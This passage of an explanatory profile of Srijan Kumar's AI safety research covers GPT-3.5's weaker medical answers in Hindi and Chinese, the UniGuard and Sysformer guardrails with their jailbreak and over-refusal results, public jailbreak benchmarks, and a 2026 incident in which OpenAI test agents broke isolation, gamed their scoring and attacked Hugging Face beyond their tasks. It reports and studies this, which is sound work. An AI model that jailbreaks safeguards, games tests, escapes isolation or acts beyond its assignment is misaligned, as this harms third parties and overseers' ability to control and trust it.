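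| Language | Answers more complete and appropriate than the expert's | Answers that contradicted the expert's | Verifiability (AUC, largest dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,857 (90%) | 11 (0.5%) | 0.92 |
| Spanish | 1,651 (80%) | 29 (1.4%) | 0.87 |
| Chinese | 1,599 (77%) | 66 (3.2%) | 0.68 |
| Hindi | 1,124 (54%) | 111 (5.4%) | 0.62 |

Contradictions were ten times as common in Hindi as in English. GPT-3.5 was also much worse at checking answers in Hindi and Chinese, so asking it to confirm its own advice would have helped least where mistakes were most common. Answers were less consistent in Hindi than in English, but much of the variation was in phrasing. Consistency was about 50% lower in Hindi by the strictest measure of shared wording, but on one of the datasets it was only 3% lower by a measure of shared meaning.

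GPT-3.5 also graded the answers for correctness. Medical experts reviewed 103 gradings in each language and agreed with about 94% in English, 95% in Spanish, 84% in Hindi and 78% in Chinese. The team struggled to recruit reviewers, and each Hindi grading had only one. The exact number of contradictions in Hindi and Chinese is therefore uncertain, and machine translation may have garbled some questions. The fall in complete answers from 90% to 54% is probably too large for either problem to explain.

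This is a safety failure even though no attacker is involved, because someone who takes the wrong dose after a bad answer is hurt just as badly as if a hacker had written it. The person asking in Hindi has no sign that the same question would have got a better answer in English, and a company that tests its chatbot only in English will not find out either. Jin and colleagues note that more than 82% of the world's population does not speak English as a first or second language. They recommend that anyone who promotes language models as a source of health information name the languages they tested, which takes little effort and seems plainly right.

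GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes in all four languages, but that alone would not close the gap between the languages.

### Two guardrails

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A guardrail is a protection placed around the model to block harmful inputs or outputs. Kumar's group has built two guardrails that leave the model unchanged, which makes them cheaper than retraining it.

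Oh, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *UniGuard*, protect models that accept both images and text. Attackers can alter an image so that the model responds with abuse, and UniGuard turns the same technique around. It adds one fixed pattern of noise to every incoming image, chosen to make harmful responses less likely:

noise = the v that minimises [sum over harmful sentences c of log P(c | system prompt, attack image + v)]

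P is the probability that the model produces sentence c. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. The harmful sentences come from a list of 574. A limit on v keeps any pixel from changing by more than a set amount, which was between 6% and 25% of the full range in the experiments. UniGuard also adds a short string to the text of the request. The team tried both a learned string, which can look like gibberish, and a handwritten instruction not to include harmful content.

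They trained the guardrail on LLaVA 1.5, an open model, and then also applied it to MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. These are the results for LLaVA:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy on harmless picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 82.0% |
| Slight blurring of the image | 39.0% | 80.1% |
| VLGuard, which retrains the model | 33.4% | 80.7% |
| UniGuard, handwritten text | 25.7% | 77.2% |
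| UniGuard, learned text | 25.2% | 81.8% |

With the learned text, UniGuard cut successful attacks by more than two thirds and barely reduced accuracy on harmless questions. The handwritten instruction protected about as well but lowered accuracy by nearly five points. Slight blurring, which requires no training, achieved three quarters of the reduction, so much of the benefit comes from disturbing the attacker's chosen pixels in any way.

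UniGuard also worked on the other four models, though some had less room for improvement. On MiniGPT-4, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 37% to 25%. Before UniGuard was added, GPT-4o's own filter already stopped about 30% of the attack prompts, and only about 10% of the rest succeeded. The team tested Gemini Pro with its safety filter switched off, so that result does not describe the product people use.

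An attack counted as successful if Perspective, an automatic rating tool, rated the response as likely to be toxic, threatening, profane, sexually explicit or an attack on someone's identity. Because this tests for offensive language, it could miss a polite, accurate answer to a dangerous technical question. Oh and colleagues also assumed that attackers cannot see the guardrail, and they did not test an attacker who had worked out how to get around it.

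Developers normally write a single system prompt to use for all requests. In *Sysformer*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) present a small network that adapts the system prompt to each request. The network changes the numerical form of the prompt that the language model receives, so the result need not correspond to any readable sentence. It first relates the parts of the system prompt to one another, then to the user's request, and repeats both steps once. The language model then receives the altered system prompt with the user's original request.

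Training rewards Sysformer when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Optional training terms help the model distinguish the two kinds of request and keep the new system prompt close to the developer's. The team tested it on five small open models, using 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests held back from training. "Before" means with an ordinary fixed system prompt.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
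|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 33% | 93% | 7% | 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10% | 90% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% | 100% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 90% | 70% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 97% | 30% | 3% |

Sysformer's effect varied by model. With a fixed prompt, Zephyr refused only a third of harmful requests and Phi only a tenth. Sysformer raised both to at least 90%, but it also increased needless refusals. The Llama models already refused every harmful request, but also many harmless ones. Sysformer removed most of these needless refusals but let a few harmful requests through. Llama-2 answered 19 more harmless requests and failed to refuse three harmful ones. Whether that is an overall improvement depends on what the three were. There were so few requests that each one changes a percentage by more than three points.

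On a second test with 94 harmful requests, some of them more sophisticated, the refusal rate was 59% for Phi and between 76% and 100% for the others. Against jailbreaks, Sysformer at first did no better than a fixed system prompt. Sharma and colleagues then added examples of six kinds of jailbreak to its training. In tests on 28 kinds, including 22 not used in training, the four models they report refused between 48% and 73% of attempts on average. Results were about the same on the six kinds used in training, so unfamiliarity was not the main problem.

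Sysformer needs access to the model's internals, so an outside company could not train it for a model available only through a chat window. It also lets the user's words influence the system prompt, which normally only the developer controls. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could create a new weakness and leave it to future work.

### Testing in public

Researchers who build a guardrail also choose the attacks they test it on. In March 2024 Lighthouz AI launched the Chatbot Guardrails Arena with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to let strangers try to break guardrails instead. Hugging Face explained that companies were giving chatbots access to internal databases, and that the arena tested whether people could trick the chatbots into revealing private information.

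Visitors chatted with two systems side by side, tried to extract information the systems were supposed to protect, and voted. The organisers planned to turn the votes into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where beating a strong opponent raises a score more than beating a weak one. According to Hugging Face's *Commit History* for the arena, the team later added GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini combined with the guardrail software NeMo Guardrails, which allows visitors to test the whole product instead of the model alone.

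The arena's strength is that visitors can try things its designers never thought of. But an Elo rating only compares systems with one another, so the top system could still leak, and its rating would not show how often.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a fixed set of 43,090 test prompts covering seven of the 13 kinds of hazard it defines. The prompts represent typical, malicious and vulnerable adult users talking to a general-purpose assistant in English. Kumar is one of about 100 authors, so the benchmark is weak evidence of his own views on testing.

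Version 0.5 was a trial run. Vidgen and colleagues warned against using it to judge whether a system was safe, and they did not name the dozen or so models they tested. They also published all the prompts, so a developer could train a model to pass. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the benchmark's creators found problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for the replacement, AILuminate v1.0, which Ghosh, Frase and colleagues describe in *AILuminate* (2025). MLCommons lists the English and French versions as available, while those in Chinese and Hindi, the languages in which GPT-3.5 did worst, are still in development.

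MLCommons has since added a jailbreak test, which compares a system's grade on ordinary harmful requests with its grade under attack. In the *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems got a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades, and none did better than "Good". This version is also preliminary. It tests only single messages in English, and MLCommons cautions that the automatic grader makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

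By 2026 the strength of guardrails varied widely between developers. In July, the nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) reported on four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It estimated the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two of the models, at an estimated cost of less than $300 per model. It found none for the other two and estimated that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000. The higher figure is no guarantee, because a skilled attacker could do better than FAR.AI's automated tools and developers have released newer models since then.

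The models that held up had layers of protection built over more than a year. Such layers can include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers. UniGuard and Sysformer each provide a single layer, and their results suggest that neither would be enough alone. FAR.AI also points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another, so strong guardrails on two models do little to stop someone who can use the other two.

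## What Kumar says about AI safety, 2023 to 2026

On his Georgia Tech page, Kumar divides most of his research between "AI for Safety", using AI to find harmful users and content, and "Safety of AI", measuring how models fail and making them harder to manipulate. REV2 and the sockpuppet detector belong to the first part, and PETGEN, UniGuard and Sysformer to the second. Kumar mostly uses the term "AI safety" for protecting people from harmful content and models from tampering, while many others who write about the subject use it mainly for keeping powerful systems under human control. Nearly all his known public comments on AI safety date from 2023 and January 2024.

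### A programme in four parts

Kumar's fullest statement on AI safety is his 2023 article explaining why he attacks detectors. In it, he sets out four lines of work: detection, robustness, attribution and mitigation.

On detection, he argues that most researchers study English text on Twitter, although about 75% of internet content is in other languages. His group tested language models on tasks such as spotting fake news, using equivalent posts in six languages, and found that the models consistently did better in English. Adding the posts' images improved performance by an average of 11.5% in the other languages and 5% in English, which narrowed the gap.

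False claims also cross from one platform to another. Kumar's group studied false posts on Twitter, Reddit and Facebook that linked to YouTube videos, and found that over 80% of them used the video as support. Since each company sees only what happens on its own site, Kumar wants platforms to share data on misinformation and hate speech. His model is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos so that each can recognise copies. This approach is harder to apply to misinformation, because anyone can reword a false claim so that it no longer matches a fingerprint, and platforms disagree more about what is misinformation than about what is terrorist propaganda. A shared list could also spread one company's mistakes to all the others.

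Kumar's work on robustness includes attacks on detectors, which he presents as a move from reacting to adversaries to anticipating them. In a talk abstract in *Advances in AI for Safety, Equity, and Well-Being*, Kumar (2023) wrote that his research "has started a paradigm shift" in this direction. In the article, he wrote that it "seeks to start" one. The second wording fits the evidence better, because the PETGEN paper demonstrated an attack but tested no defence.

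Attribution means measuring the harm that online content does and how much recommender systems contribute to it. Kumar expected the problem to "skyrocket" as ChatGPT and image generators made fake evidence easy to produce. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave him a grant to study health misinformation that provokes violence against Asian and Black communities.

For Kumar, mitigation means helping people answer false claims. In his group's COVID-19 data, ordinary users wrote 96% of the replies that countered misinformation, but two thirds of those replies were rude and gave no evidence. The National Science Foundation is funding work on better replies and on detectors that use people's replies to identify false posts. An adversary can fool these detectors by posting fake replies from many accounts, so the project also includes work on robustness, according to Georgia Tech's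 *Faculty Receives NSF CAREER Award to Detect and Counter Social Media Misinformation*.

### Comments on language models and regulation

In July 2023, when his group presented its papers on few-shot learning and image search, Kumar said that language models were becoming part of many products and that it was important to understand "when, how, and why these AI models will fail". He added, in Georgia Tech's *Robustness*, that once researchers have identified these failures, "these models can be updated and made more robust". Making models more robust has proved harder than that suggests, as his group found when it trained Sysformer to resist jailbreaks.

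The same month, he commented on software that rates how toxic a text is. He told Fast Company that building and using such classifiers "without amplifying biases and errors" was "not straightforward" (*Google's Jigsaw was trying to fight toxic speech with AI*, 2023). The article was about AI companies that used one of these tools, Perspective, to make their language models less offensive, according to a summary posted by the user tedlistens on the news site Slashdot. A year later, Kumar's group used Perspective to decide whether attacks on UniGuard had succeeded, so his warning applies to that result too.

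He also gave a long podcast interview in 2023 to Jay Shah, a PhD student at Arizona State University. The published time stamps list topics including ChatGPT and misinformation, Twitter's Birdwatch, and adversarial training.

In November 2023 Kumar and six co-authors published a commentary on disinformation, meaning deliberate deception. *Research can help to tackle AI-generated disinformation* (Feuerriegel, DiResta and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI changes the scale, speed, ease of production and personalisation of disinformation. Scale and speed are a particular problem for fact-checkers, because a fake image takes seconds to make but a long time to debunk. The paper's examples include fabricated pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of Pope Francis in designer clothes, which show how easy such images are to make but not how many people they fooled.

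Kumar returned to personalisation in January 2024, when Georgia Tech asked its experts about President Biden's executive order on AI for *The Challenges of Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He expected scammers to tailor their messages to what each person "might be willing to fall prey to". Georgia Tech cited a report that phishing emails had risen by 1,267% since ChatGPT's launch, and Kumar attributed the rise to the technology's availability and a failure to rein in "bad actors". He may be right, but the timing alone does not show what caused the rise, and the article gives no figure for how many of the emails were written with AI.

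Kumar then said, "AI is not going to autonomously do all of those bad things". He added that the order "can ensure there are consequences for people who misuse it". He probably overstated what the order could do. The main provisions that Georgia Tech described applied to developers and government agencies. For instance, companies training models that posed a serious risk to national security had to notify the government and share their safety test results. None of those provisions set a penalty for scammers, whose frauds were already illegal.

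The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Three days later, he ordered a review of everything the government had done under it (Fortune, 2025).

### Misinformation and anxiety

Kumar's research starts from the assumption that misinformation harms people. Sometimes the harm is obvious, as when people swallowed chlorine dioxide because advertisers called it a cure for COVID-19. Harm to mental health is harder to measure. In *Examining the impact of sharing COVID-19 misinformation online on mental health* (2022), Verma, Bhardwaj and colleagues, including Kumar, tried to estimate it from Twitter posts.

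They collected over 80 million posts by 76,985 users, from January 2019 to mid-July 2020, and analysed about 30 million of them. One model identified false statements about COVID-19, such as claims that 5G spread the virus or that gargling warm water prevented it. Another gave each post an anxiety score from 0 to 1 based on its language. They then compared 1,288 users who had shared at least five false posts with 31,002 who had shared none.

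A simple comparison would have been misleading, because anxious people may be more likely to share false claims in the first place. So the team grouped users by how likely they were to share misinformation, judging by their earlier anxiety, their activity on Twitter and their language. Within each group, they compared how much anxiety rose after a sharer's first false post, or after a randomly assigned date for people who had shared none:

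relative effect = [(rise among sharers) − (rise among non-sharers)] ÷ (rise among non-sharers)

The result was 2.011, meaning that sharers' anxiety score rose about three times as much as that of comparable non-sharers.

Matching can only account for differences that the researchers measured. Suppose someone's father caught COVID-19 in March 2020. His illness might have made that person more anxious and also led them to share supposed cures, even if the false posts had no effect on their anxiety. Nothing in their 2019 posts would have revealed this, so the researchers would have matched them with someone whose family was well. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule out such hidden causes. They chose it partly because exposing people to frightening falsehoods in a randomised trial could be unethical.

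The article also uses sharing as a proxy for reading, so someone who read false claims without sharing any counted as a non-sharer. A post warning that the virus is a biological weapon may sound anxious, and the article does not mention excluding the false posts from the anxiety scores, so part of the rise in anxiety could come from the wording of the misinformation.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on how many false posts someone must share to count as a sharer. It was 1.082 with a minimum of three and 4.639 with a minimum of seven. Verma and colleagues describe their results as not sensitive to this choice, which is true only of the effect's direction. A larger effect among heavier sharers is consistent with misinformation causing anxiety, but also with anxious people sharing more of it.

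Their findings about particular groups are weaker still. They inferred sex and race from names, and education from how complex a person's posts were. The relative increase was 163% for women and 152% for men, and the article reports no test of this small gap. Anxiety rose less among users with more complex posts, but the margins of error for that trend included zero once the team removed outliers.

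The study gives good evidence that the writing of people who shared COVID-19 misinformation became more anxious, but much weaker evidence that the misinformation was the cause. The randomised election experiment by Linegar and colleagues is better evidence that misinformation affects people, although a change in belief is not in itself an injury.

### Misuse and autonomous action

Kumar also seems to assume that the danger comes from people who misuse AI, since he said that AI will not "autonomously do all of those bad things." He was talking about scams, and the remark may not reflect his whole view. He has no known public statement on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), the risk of human extinction or pausing AI development, and none on regulation since Biden's order. None of the six media appearances listed on Georgia Tech's *Srijan Kumar* page mentions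 the first three topics in its title. His silence is not evidence of what he thinks about them.

The case for concentrating on misuse is strong. Fraudsters are already numerous, have clear motives and do not need an especially advanced model. The hoaxes, fake reviews and evaded bans that Kumar studied were all the work of people. Even when software acts without step-by-step instructions, somebody chose to build and run it, and blaming the software could excuse that person. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, thinks fears of AI wiping out humanity are misplaced. He argues that computer scientists are so absorbed in how AI works that they misjudge its social and political implications.

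People who worry about autonomous action by AI systems start from how developers train them. Training rewards a model for scoring well, but a high score does not always mean the model did what the developer wanted. MisinfoCorrect's scoring rule, for example, cannot measure whether a reply changed anyone's mind. A model may learn to score well in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. The more capable and persistent the model, the more damage this can do, even if everyone involved means well.

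Something close to this happened in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but one of them found a way to leave messages for the others. About 1,200 agents then exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the company that had launched the Chatbot Guardrails Arena with Lighthouz AI. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the AI evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research.

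Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the test to check how they had got those answers, but it did not. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face.

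The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Some of the counts may be wrong, but OpenAI has confirmed that its agents carried out the attack.

Misuse is an incomplete account of the danger from AI, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Someone who sees misuse as the main danger could reply that people caused this too, since OpenAI set the agents a hacking test, included impossible tasks and failed to isolate them. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible, but carelessness is different from misuse, and arresting scammers would not have prevented the attack.

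The break-in is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary of the findings that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, still calls the break-in "a major warning shot". The worry is that the same persistence could do far more harm in a system with more power and a more important goal. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that persistence is useful but "can amplify misalignment". METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced this behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

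The two dangers also overlap, since OpenAI warns that attackers may start using groups of autonomous agents. Better isolation and monitoring would help against both. In 2024, Kumar mentioned consequences for people who misuse AI as a remedy, but these would help only when there is a person to deter.

### From chatbots to freight

Lighthouz AI, which tested chatbots in 2024, now automates the finances of freight brokers, the firms that match cargo with trucking companies. Its software reads the trucking companies' bills and delivery documents, checks them against the agreed rates, flags duplicate charges and overbilling, and invoices customers. *Lighthouz AI*, a profile by the company's start-up investor Y Combinator, lists Kumar as chief executive and does not mention the chatbot testing. Kumar has given no known public explanation for the change, though detecting false charges is similar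 to detecting false reviews.

Kumar also said in January 2024 that AI's effect on jobs was "less a matter of AI replacing workers and more of reskilling people", and compared it to the arrival of assembly lines in car factories. Lighthouz AI now says, in Y Combinator's *Jobs at Lighthouz AI*, that it is "replacing manual audits", that one accounts specialist can handle four to five times as much work, and that customers can grow "without adding headcount". If these sales claims are accurate, a broker whose business is not growing will need fewer accounts specialists, and some of them will need new jobs as well as new skills.
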